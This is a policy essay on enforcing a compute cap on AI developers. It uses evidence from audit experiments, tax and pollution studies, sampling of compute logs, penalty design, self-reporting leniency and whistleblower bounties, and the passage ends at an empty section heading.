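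If the auditors' readings clustered just under the limit because factories spent just enough on pollution control to comply, the engineers' readings should have clustered there too, and they did not. Some of the gap may exist because factories cleaned up for the auditors, who booked their visits in advance, and not for the engineers. But this is unlikely to explain all of it, because factories in the reformed system also knew their auditor's dates, and their auditors reported far more violations. The engineers also found more very clean factories than the auditors had, probably because it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure a low one properly.

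### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the rest under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, whom the factory had to accept. They paid the auditor about $900 from a central fund, enough to cover the work and a modest profit, regardless of the findings. Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew how likely a check was but not which readings would be checked. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

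The auditors' accuracy score was based on the gap between their reading and the engineers':

*gap* = (*auditor's reading* − *engineers' reading*) / *standard deviation of the engineers' readings*

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. A gap of zero meant that the auditor and the engineers agreed on average. Under the old system the average gap was −0.30 standard deviations, so auditors reported too little pollution. The reform removed nearly 70% of that gap and cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%.

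Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more violations at factories in the reformed system than at factories in the old one. This makes it unlikely that the reform simply attracted more honest auditors, or that auditors in the old system didn't know how to measure pollution.

Some false reporting continued in the reformed system, where auditors placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers. About 30% of the factories in each group submitted no audit in the first year. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

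### Whether it matters who pays

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed to the improvement. The accuracy bonus may have helped, since reported pollution fell through the first year and then jumped at the start of the second, just when the bonus began. Back-checks may have helped too. Late in the second year, engineers began visiting factories in the old system as well, and audit firms that had recently had such a visit reported more accurately there. Neither comparison was randomized, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

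Beijing's carbon market lost no accuracy in the first year that companies paid their own verifiers, but the city was still checking the verifiers' work closely. Frequent back-checks may therefore make up for an auditor's dependence on its client. Independence seems less likely to make up for a lack of back-checks, because an auditor with a fixed fee and no supervision could still do no work or take a bribe.

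A compute regulator could copy most of the Gujarat reform. It could assign each developer an auditor and pay the auditors from fees charged to developers. It would have fewer auditors to choose from than Gujarat's regulator did, and a new auditor would need time to understand a developer's systems. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggested assigning an auditor for more than one year. If a firm offered to examine a developer's records for less than the staff time would cost, the regulator should suspect that the firm didn't intend to examine them.

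### What the factories did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams a litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Many factories were so far above the limit that a cut of this size still left them in breach. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

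Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the pollution board punished them most. The board used its harshest measures (a closure notice or loss of electricity) in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times over. The average reduction depends on a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

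More honest audits therefore reduced pollution mainly where the board was likely to act on them. A regulator that overlooked small breaches of a compute cap might get accurate reports of those breaches without reducing them. The reform still looked worthwhile in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues put its cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they called these figures far from definitive.

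### Danish taxpayers and the income others report

The regulator in Gujarat depended on an auditor for its information, whereas Danish tax officials get most of theirs from employers, banks and others, who report about 95% of people's income. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested how much this matters in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, using a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited half of them and deliberately did not audit the other half.

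An earlier version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* put the evasion rate at 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Combining these rates gives an overall figure of about 2%:

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 37% ≈ 2.1%

The 5% of income without a third-party report accounts for nearly nine tenths of the evasion. This suggests that Danes often cheat when they can, and that the overall evasion rate is low because they have few opportunities rather than because they are unusually honest.

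As in the United States, self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways, so reporting may not explain the whole gap between the two rates. Danish auditors presumably also missed some hidden income, which would make the 37% too low.

GAO's American figures of about 1% and 55% show much the same pattern. The latest IRS projections, for 2022, are almost unchanged, with misreporting at 1% for wages and 55% for income from unincorporated businesses other than farms, according to MY-CPE's *What's Driving the IRS Tax Gap in 2022?*. The American rates are net of overstatements and include the IRS's allowance for undetected income, so comparing 55% with Denmark's 37% doesn't show that Americans cheat more than Danes.

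The IRS also finds that people comply best when the payer withholds the tax as well as reporting the income. Taxpayers then have to ask for money back instead of handing it over. People and companies voluntarily pay about 92% of employment taxes, 87% of corporate tax and 80% of individual income tax on time, according to MY-CPE's summary. The overall share is about 85%.

The unpaid 15% came to $696 billion for 2022, or $606 billion after late payments and enforcement, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a Washington think tank. CRFB's *Primer* attributes 77% of the $696 billion to people and companies that filed a return but reported too little tax. These are the latest rates, but the IRS based them largely on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, which it projected forward. The overall rate has held steady partly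 because the IRS assumes that people still behave as they did then.

### Warning letters in Denmark and Norway

The year after the Danish audits, the tax authority sent letters to randomly chosen people in both halves of the sample, warning some of a 50% chance of an audit and others of a 100% chance. In a simple model where people weigh the gain from lying against the risk of being caught, such a sharp increase in that risk should have produced a large response.

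The response was small. Letters and earlier audits led people to report more of the income that only they could report, but had no effect on the 95% of income that third parties reported. A letter could add little there because people already expected the authority to notice a false figure. A previous audit raised reported income by only about 1%, according to Telle's (2012) summary of the Danish results in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*. But people had been hiding only about 2% of their income, so an audit may have recovered a substantial part of what was missing.

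Telle's own experiment in Norway compared self-reports directly with inspections. The country's environmental agency wanted to know whether about 2,000 importers of Asian goods, such as toys and electronics, were following rules on hazardous substances. It carried out 534 audits from 2007 to 2010. It chose at random which companies to visit and which to ask to fill in the same form themselves and post it back.

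Inspectors found violations at 54% of the companies they visited, while only 30% of the self-reports revealed one. Because the agency assigned the two kinds of audit at random, the true violation rates in both groups should have been about the same. So at least four in nine violators didn't reveal a violation on their own forms. Some may not have understood the rules well enough to know they were breaking them, and the agency didn't record how serious the violations were. But this is unusually direct evidence on self-certification, because the two kinds of audit asked the same questions and differed only in who answered them.

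The Norwegian agency also sent some importers a letter announcing more audits. Inspections and self-reports later revealed violations at 41% of the companies that received it and 33% of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Actual audits did reduce violations, which were found at 26% of companies audited the year before and 41% of the others. A visit improved compliance more than a self-report did.

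Telle thought the agency's practice of warning violators first might explain both results. If a first offence brings only a warning, a company can wait for an audit and then comply. That policy would be worse for a compute cap than it was for toys, because a developer could finish a forbidden run before its first warning and keep the model.

### Pollution on days without a monitor

Random selection also matters for the timing of checks. Many US air pollution monitors take a reading only every sixth day, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used NASA satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. With a six-day cycle, each reading falls on a different day of the week from the last, so weekly routines can't explain a difference.

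Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Sites with daily monitors had no such gap. At other sites, the gap disappeared once the monitor closed, because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the rest. People had apparently been reducing pollution on monitored days without polluting more later in the week to make up for it.

The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was close to zero when the air had been clean. The monitors were therefore least representative where the EPA most needed accurate readings. Similarly, a developer would have a strong reason to find out when an inspector was coming only if it was near the compute cap.

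Zou couldn't establish exactly who was responsible. The penalties for dirty air fall on whole counties, and local governments seem to have contributed to the gap. On monitored days, they were about 10% more likely to begin a public pollution warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy. Some of the gap probably also came from factories that could easily adjust their output, since large gaps were more common in places with many wood product manufacturers.

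More frequent readings reduced the problem. At sites with a reading every third day, the gap was under 0.3% and could have been chance. But the EPA estimated in 1993 that a daily monitor cost about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one that ran every sixth day. For computing, by contrast, an auditor can sample from a whole year's log after the year has ended, so making the choice unpredictable costs nothing extra. The regulator should collect the log before drawing the sample, so that the developer can't alter the chosen entries.

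### Drawing 60 entries from a compute log

Suppose a developer logs every job its AI chips run and how many chip-hours the job takes (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). An auditor draws *n* chip-hours at random and examines the job that each belongs to. If a forbidden run makes up a share *s* of all the logged chip-hours, the chance that the sample includes it at least once is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

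If a run makes up 5% of the log, each draw has a 95% chance of missing it. The chance that all 60 draws miss it is 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of including it. The number of draws needed depends on the run's share of the log, not on the total number of jobs.

| Forbidden run's share of logged chip-hours | Draws needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|
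| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The auditor must draw entries in proportion to their chip-hours. If the forbidden run were one of 10,000 entries in the log and each entry had the same chance of being drawn, a sample of 60 would include the run only 0.6% of the time. With drawing by chip-hours, splitting the run into many small entries doesn't help the developer either, because together they still make up 5% of the total. However, the auditor would have to recognise the pieces as parts of one run.

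Auditors need larger samples for larger developers. On chips that have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieve 40% of it, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. That is 8% of a year's computing for a developer with 100,000 such chips in constant use, and the auditor would need 37 draws. For a developer with a million chips, it is 0.8%, and the auditor would need about 380. An auditor could manage that many jobs in a year, at least if each took hours rather than weeks to examine.

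An auditor can sample a run and still fail to catch it. If the developer has labelled the run as work for users and the auditor spots the false label only half the time, the chance of catching it with 60 draws falls from 95% to 78%. This assumes that each draw gives the auditor an independent chance to notice. If the same disguise works every time, more draws won't help. Auditors can also flag honest developers by mistake. If an auditor wrongly flags 1% of innocent jobs, a sample of 60 will produce at least one false alarm about 45% of the time, so the regulator would need a second, closer examination before accusing anyone.

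If the developer left the run out of the log, *s* is zero and so is the chance of finding it, however many entries the auditor draws. Good sampling gives a cheating developer more reason to omit the run than to mislabel it. The regulator would need information from outside the log, such as a cloud provider's records, to find an omitted run.

### Sampling jobs instead of companies

Tax authorities sample people because there are millions of them. Only a handful of developers train the largest models, so a regulator would learn much less by sampling companies. If one of five developers has broken the cap and the regulator audits one at random each year, it has a 20% chance each year of picking that developer. The regulator could not infer anything about the other four from a clean result, because five companies are too few and too different to represent one another.

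If the regulator instead audits all five every year and samples 60 chip-hours from each log, it examines at most 300 jobs and has a 95% chance of including a declared run that makes up 5% of the offender's log. To deter a lie, the penalty must be more than five times the gain from lying when the chance of detection is 20%, but only slightly more than the gain when it is 95%. The 95% figure assumes that the auditor recognises the run and that the developer can't leave it out of the log.

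Another reason to audit every developer is the Norwegian finding that an audit improved compliance when an announcement didn't. Auditing everyone would also treat competitors equally, which matters when an audit exposes commercial secrets and takes up engineers' time.

The regulator would still have to check the auditors. In a sample of 60, a run that makes up 5% of the log appears three times on average. Suppose a friendly auditor covered up all three appearances. If a second team re-examined a random 20% of the sample, as in Gujarat, it would have only about a 50% chance of checking at least one of them. Re-examining half of the sample would raise that chance to nearly 90%. The second team could also work from the same stored records as the first, whereas the engineers in Gujarat had to measure smoke and waste water that had changed since the auditor's visit.

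## Penalties for false certification

An auditor who samples a developer's compute log can't find a training run that the developer left out of it. The regulator might still learn of the run some other way, perhaps from an employee, and a large enough penalty could deter the developer even if the risk of that is small. The maximum penalties in California's and New York's AI laws are far too low to do this when a violation is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The EU's maximum comes closer, at least for a company with very large sales.

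### Fewer investigators and bigger fines

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats crime as an economic choice, in which people break the law if they expect to gain more than they would by spending the same time and money on something else. A government can discourage them by making conviction more likely or punishment more severe. Convicting more offenders requires more spending on police, investigators and courts, while a larger fine costs society almost nothing because the money only changes hands.

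A 50% chance of a $1 billion fine and a 1% chance of a $50 billion fine both have an expected penalty of $500 million, but the second needs far fewer investigators. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few enormously. The case for this policy is even stronger if offenders dislike risk.

A compute regulator could raise fines only so far, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Offenders may also respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. Becker noted that people with judicial experience tend to think so, and that early studies of US crime statistics usually supported this view. In Becker's model, this means that offenders enjoy taking risks. They may also assume nobody will catch them, in which case a larger fine would make little difference.

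If every breach drew the maximum fine, a developer that had already gone 1% over a compute cap would face no extra penalty for going ten times over it. A charge for each unit of excess compute, like the Acid Rain Program's charge for each excess ton of emissions, would give the developer a reason to stop.

### If breaking the cap is worth $500 million

Suppose that a developer would gain $500 million by breaking a compute cap and certifying that it had complied, and that it has a 20% chance of being caught. Lying pays unless the expected penalty is greater than the gain, so the penalty must be more than

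$500 million / 0.20 = $2.5 billion

If the chance of detection were 50%, a penalty just above $1 billion would be enough. At 5%, it would have to exceed $10 billion.

The 20% has to be the chance that the developer actually pays. If a regulator would discover 40% of hidden runs but could prove only half of those cases, the chance is 20%. Delay also weakens a penalty. To a company that discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $2.5 billion fine due in five years equals about $1.55 billion today, so the fine would have to be about $4 billion to have the same effect. Volkswagen's US bill shows that penalties on this scale are possible, though it combined several settlements.

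### The maximum penalties in current law

The laws compared here punish some false statements, so their maximum penalties show what legislators have been willing to impose, though none of these laws sets a compute cap.

California's SB 53 applies its penalties to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Section 22757.15 of the California Business and Professions Code sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill in response to opposition, according to an analysis of *SB 53* by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which would have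 raised the chance of detection.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its own published safety framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A false figure for training compute would not obviously break this ban unless it was also misleading about one of those subjects. A state that wanted to enforce a compute cap would need to make the certificate itself a required document.

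New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. The Attorney General can sue large developers that make false statements or fail to file required reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the bill the legislature originally passed. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and negligence is easier to prove than a deliberate lie.

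Two older US laws could also apply. Knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to the federal government is a crime, with a maximum of five years in prison in most cases. A court can fine a convicted company up to twice what it gained from the offence. The False Claims Act makes anyone who knowingly cheats the government out of money pay three times the government's loss, plus a fixed sum for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive could not escape liability by avoiding the facts. Because the Act concerns government money, it probably would not apply if a developer had only lied to a regulator. It might apply if the developer sold its model to a federal agency under a contract that required compliance with the cap.

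The table applies each maximum to the $500 million example. It assumes one violation, and ignores prison and damage to the company's reputation.

| Law | Maximum financial penalty for a company | Chance of detection needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|---|
| US criminal law on false statements | Twice the gain, or $1 billion here | Above 50% |
| False Claims Act | Three times the government's loss, plus a sum per claim | Depends on the loss |
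| EU AI Act, for a company with $50 billion in turnover | 3% of turnover, or $1.5 billion | Above 33% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Even certain detection is not enough |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Even certain detection is not enough |

With a 20% chance of detection, California's maximum penalty has an expected cost of $200,000, or 0.04% of the gain. Prosecutors might be able to count several false statements as separate violations, but they would need more than 2,500 violations to deter the developer. The EU's maximum penalty has an expected cost of $300 million, so the developer would still gain $200 million on average. That penalty would deter this developer only if the chance of detection were above one in three. At a 20% chance, a fine of 3% of turnover would deter only a company with turnover above about $83 billion.

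A penalty based on turnover is weakest against a small company with a lot to gain. A start-up with $2 billion in sales would risk only $60 million under the EU rule, even if breaking the cap let it catch up with the market leader. The American rule of twice the gain adjusts for this, but it can't deter any lie with less than a 50% chance of detection.

### What customers and investors add to the penalty

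Fines are only part of what a company loses when it is caught. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and courts and regulators imposed no fine or civil settlement on more than half of the companies. But the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as news of the misconduct came out.

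Some of that fall only corrected a share price that false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues estimated that this correction made up about a quarter of the loss and that expected legal penalties made up 9%. They attributed the remaining two thirds to lost reputation, meaning that investors, customers and suppliers would offer the company worse terms. By this estimate, lost reputation cost companies more than 7.5 times as much as legal penalties.

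If the same proportions applied to an AI developer worth $100 billion, lost reputation alone would cost it about $25 billion, ten times the penalty needed in the example above. California's $1 million would add little to that. But the researchers calculated the reputational loss by subtracting their estimates of the other two parts from the total loss, so errors in those estimates affect it.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) also describes a timing problem in US studies. News of a case can emerge over several years, through rumours, an investigation, charges and lawsuits, so unrelated events can easily affect the measured loss. The paper therefore studies the UK between 2001 and 2011, when financial regulators announced a case only once it was finished and the fine was known. Reputational losses there were nearly nine times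 the fines, which supports the American result.

However, those losses appeared only when a company had harmed its customers or investors. When the victims did no business with the company, as in money laundering, its share price did not react. Armour and colleagues also found smaller losses at larger companies, and no relation between the loss and the size of the fine, so a regulator can't estimate the reputational penalty by multiplying the legal one. They mention another recent study, of a large sample of corporate lawsuits, that found smaller reputational losses than earlier research had, and suggest that it may have included less serious cases.

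A compute cap is meant to protect the public, and a developer's customers might even benefit from a violation because they would get a better model, though some would presumably worry that a company willing to lie about its compute would also lie about data security. A regulator should therefore not count on the market to punish a false compute certificate as heavily as it punishes false accounts. In a VoxEU column, the same researchers argued that legal penalties should be much greater where the victims are third parties.

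### How one fine affects other companies

A fine can also improve compliance at companies that were not fined. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its water pollution every month, and just over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month. After a state fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two thirds over the next year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill.

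Formal orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect, and an additional inspection had much less effect than an additional fine. Shimshack and Ward think this is because a fine shows every mill that the regulator is willing to use its powers. Mills may have had good reason to doubt that willingness, since regulators punished few of the violations they detected and only eight of the 23 authorities in the study issued any fines for these pollutants.

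Because the mills reported their own pollution, the figures would show the same improvement if a fine had frightened the other mills into hiding violations. To test this, Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported differently when an inspector was present, and found no significant difference, even after recent fines. But inspectors had to discuss their plans with the mill's managers first, and the researchers acknowledged that a mill could have cleaned up quickly for the visit. Employees could also go to prison for intentional misreporting, which probably helped to deter it.

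The leading AI developers watch each other at least as closely as paper mills do, so the first large fine for a false compute certificate would probably influence all of them. If the first case ended in a warning, they would learn to expect light penalties.

### Penalties for the people who sign

Shareholders pay a company's fine for false certification, and the executive who signed the certificate may still keep the bonus it helped to earn. In *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) estimated what executives gained and lost from serious accounting misconduct between 2003 and 2015. The gains included bonuses and profits on shares, and the losses included fines, lost earnings and the fall in the value of the executives' shares after discovery.

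The average executive caught in misconduct gained $10 million and lost $26.7 million, but 25.9% still came out ahead. Companies fired only 7% of those who came out ahead, compared with 39% of the whole sample. If executives had expected a 25% chance of detection, misconduct would have been worthwhile for more than half of them.

These estimates probably make misconduct look more profitable than it is. The researchers left out people under criminal investigation because they could not put a dollar value on prison. Their sample also included executives who had not been formally accused of fraud, but whose companies' shares fell sharply when the companies corrected their accounts. Among executives whom the SEC had accused of fraud, only 2.7% gained more than they lost. Personal penalties therefore seem to work fairly well only when a regulator brings a case.

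The civil penalties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models fall on companies. A compute law could follow Sarbanes-Oxley and threaten executives who sign false certifications with prison, which can deter them even if their company could easily afford the fine. Signatories should also have to vouch for the system that produces the compute figures, as they do for company accounts.

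Personal liability can also discourage a company's staff from reporting problems internally. An engineer who helped hide a training run might tell nobody if the company would get leniency for confessing but the engineer would be prosecuted. Angelucci and Han, in research on corporate crime, point out that leniency schemes for companies that report themselves often also protect the employees involved.

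### Losing the right to use the model

A regulator could also ban the model that broke the cap, which would take away some of the developer's gain. Suppose the illegal model would earn its $500 million evenly over two years. If the regulator bans it after six months, the developer loses $375 million. With a 20% chance of detection, the ban reduces the fine needed to deter violations from $2.5 billion to about $2.1 billion. The effect is fairly small because four in five violators are never caught and so lose nothing from the ban.

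A ban on selling any models would be far more severe. A company with $50 billion in annual turnover takes in $2.5 billion every 18 days. Its profit would fall by less than its sales, because some of its costs would fall too, but customers who switched to a competitor might not come back. The AI Act already allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and to fine a provider that refuses.

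A developer could reasonably doubt that a regulator would ever shut down all its models, because many businesses and public services might depend on them. A threat to ban only the illegal model is more credible. But the developer may already have used that model to write code, produce training data or design its successor, and a ban would not remove those benefits.

### Giving companies a reason to confess

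Suppose a developer certifies in January that it stayed under the cap, then discovers in March that a subsidiary's training run exceeded it. If admitting this brings the full penalty, the developer is better off staying quiet, because silence brings only a chance of the same penalty. A heavier penalty doesn't change this, since it also applies to developers who admit the violation. The same problem arose for executives, who seemed more likely to face penalties after admitting weak accounting controls.

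*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analysed a system in which violators who report themselves pay a smaller but certain penalty. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to catch them, and the violators no longer face the risk of a much larger fine. The scheme need not encourage violations if the smaller penalty is close to what a violator would expect to pay by staying silent.

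In terms of the earlier example, the penalty for those who confess, *R*, must satisfy

*G* < *R* < *p* × *F*

If *R*, the charge for confessing, is below the gain *G*, a developer can break the cap, confess and keep a profit. If *R* is above the expected penalty for silence, *p* × *F*, nobody confesses. With a gain of $500 million, a 20% chance of detection and a full penalty of $3 billion, *R* has to be between $500 million and $600 million. Leniency works only if the full penalty is severe. With a full penalty of $1 million, as in California, developers would confess only if the charge were below $200,000, which is too small to deter anyone.

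The False Claims Act has a version of this. A company that reports a violation within 30 days of learning of it, before any case has begun, and then cooperates fully may pay double the government's loss instead of triple. The EPA goes further under its Audit Policy. It can waive the punitive part of the fine for companies that find, disclose and correct their own environmental violations, though they may still have to give up whatever they saved by breaking the rules. Making them give up those savings fits the lower limit on *R*, because a violator should not profit by confessing.

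The evidence on the Audit Policy is mixed. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance. Regulators treated the disclosures as a sign of good behaviour and moved enforcement resources elsewhere. But in a 2008 version of the research, Toffel and Short found these effects only at facilities that already had clean records. Companies with poor records might disclose violations to reduce scrutiny without changing much else.

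The violations that companies disclose have also tended to be minor. More than 90% of those disclosed under the policy from 1994 to 1999 concerned reporting and record-keeping, according to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, which cites research by Pfaff and Sanchirico. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) gives reasons companies might find the offer unattractive, including uncertainty about whether the EPA would still prosecute them. A similar policy for compute would probably bring in useful corrections of miscounted runs but few confessions of deliberate violations.

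### Honest mistakes

Heavy penalties worry honest developers as well as dishonest ones. Training compute is partly an estimate, and a company that fears a ruinous penalty for a wrong figure might avoid looking for errors or hedge its estimate heavily. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith removes much of that fear. The exemption also gives a dishonest developer a defence, because the regulator has to show that a wrong figure was unreasonable or that the developer didn't believe it.

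US securities law had a similar difficulty. Karpoff and colleagues explain that before 1977 authorities struggled to punish false accounts because they had to prove intent. Congress then required companies to keep accurate books and adequate controls, and the SEC could enforce those duties without proving intent. A compute law could likewise impose a modest penalty for any materially wrong figure and reserve the multibillion-dollar penalty for lies that regulators can prove.

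Developers would also need a way to correct a certificate for a reduced penalty. That option should end once an investigation begins, or a developer could certify a false figure and correct it only if someone noticed. If the correction shows that the developer broke the cap, it should have to give up what it gained, even if the mistake was honest.

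## Whistleblower rewards

An engineer who worked on an undeclared training run knows about it even if the developer kept it out of every log. If she tells the regulator, the developer could face a large penalty for false certification. But reporting an employer can end a career, so under some US laws the government pays whistleblowers a bounty, usually a share of the money it collects. Studies of fraud suggest that bounties expose more violations and prevent some others. Neither California's AI law nor the EU's provides for a bounty, and California's protection against retaliation doesn't cover many of the people who might notice a hidden run.

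### How the SEC pays for tips

Congress set up the SEC's programme in 2010, after the financial crisis. To qualify, a person must volunteer original information, from their own knowledge or analysis, that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects, so a $50 million fine, if paid in full, would bring the whistleblower $5 million to $15 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a tip that saved investigators a lot of time on a complicated case but had earned no payment, because the SEC had not collected any money when it decided the award.

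The percentage depends mainly on how useful the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. The SEC pays less to people who took part in the misconduct or waited too long to report it. In the 2025 fiscal year it reduced four awards for participation and eight for delay. Both rules would suit a compute cap. The people who know most about a hidden run probably helped with it, so a regulator that refused to pay them anything would lose its best witnesses. And if the fine grew with the excess compute, an employee promised a fixed percentage could earn more by waiting to report the run.

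An employee deciding whether to risk their job can't count on a reward from the SEC. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, though two people sent about 12,000 of them. It awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, an average of about $1.3 million, down from over $255 million to 47 people the year before, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). A few very large cases can change the total a lot, so one bad year doesn't prove that the programme is in decline. But the SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August its payouts were slightly ahead of 2025, but Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, found that the average award had never been smaller.

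### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act gives whistleblowers a bigger role. It lets a private person who knows that someone has cheated the government out of money sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a *qui tam* suit. The whistleblower files the suit in secret, and the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. If it does and the case succeeds, the whistleblower normally receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can pursue the case alone and receive 25% to 30% of any recovery.

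Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in the 2025 fiscal year, while the government opened 401 investigations itself, according to the Justice Department. Settlements and judgments came to more than $6.8 billion, also a record. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Received Record $6.8 Billion From False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) attributes more than $5.3 billion of that to whistleblowers' suits. The total somewhat overstates the year's recoveries because it includes judgments still under appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against a drug company, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. Whistleblowers received less than the year before, according to National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026).

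The Act would rarely cover a false compute certificate, but a similar right to continue a case without the government would be valuable under a compute cap if the regulator were short of staff or under political pressure not to pursue a leading developer. The right is legally contested. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected one argument that private suits are unconstitutional, but sent the case back for a lower court to consider others. Two more appeals courts have similar challenges before them, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

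### What money adds

Large recoveries don't show that bounties work, because some of the cases would have come out anyway. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) covers 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases that the companies didn't reveal themselves, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

The SEC's programme did not exist yet, but healthcare employees could often earn a bounty under the False Claims Act because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. But there were few healthcare cases, and a nurse or billing clerk may see more of a fraud than an employee in another industry would.

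Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021) dealt with that problem in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* by comparing suits under the same law. US appeals courts sometimes interpret the False Claims Act differently, so a ruling can change a whistleblower's likely reward in only part of the country. Where rulings raised the likely reward, people filed more suits. The Justice Department also investigated them for longer and joined a larger share, and more of them ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted opportunists, the share the department joined should have fallen.

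For a compute cap, it matters even more whether bounties deter companies from cheating. Berger and Lee (2022) tested this in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Before 2010, some companies already faced whistleblower suits under state laws because state pension funds had invested in them. The SEC's new programme changed less for these companies, so Berger and Lee used them as a comparison group. They estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the newly exposed companies by 12% to 22%. Researchers can't observe fraud directly, so the estimate depends on how well their measures capture it. Even if the estimate is right, roughly four fifths of the fraud continued.

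In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis compared what Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, spent on treatments involved in whistleblower suits with what it spent on a weighted mix of similar treatments that the suits had not touched. Suits that settled for $1.9 billion saved Medicare nearly $19 billion over about five years. These were major, successful cases, so a typical suit probably saves much less. Whistleblowing is also better suited to medical billing than to training runs. A hospital that overcharges does so every week, so stopping it saves money for years, but a forbidden training run may be over before anyone investigates.

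### Weak tips, bypassed managers and lost jobs

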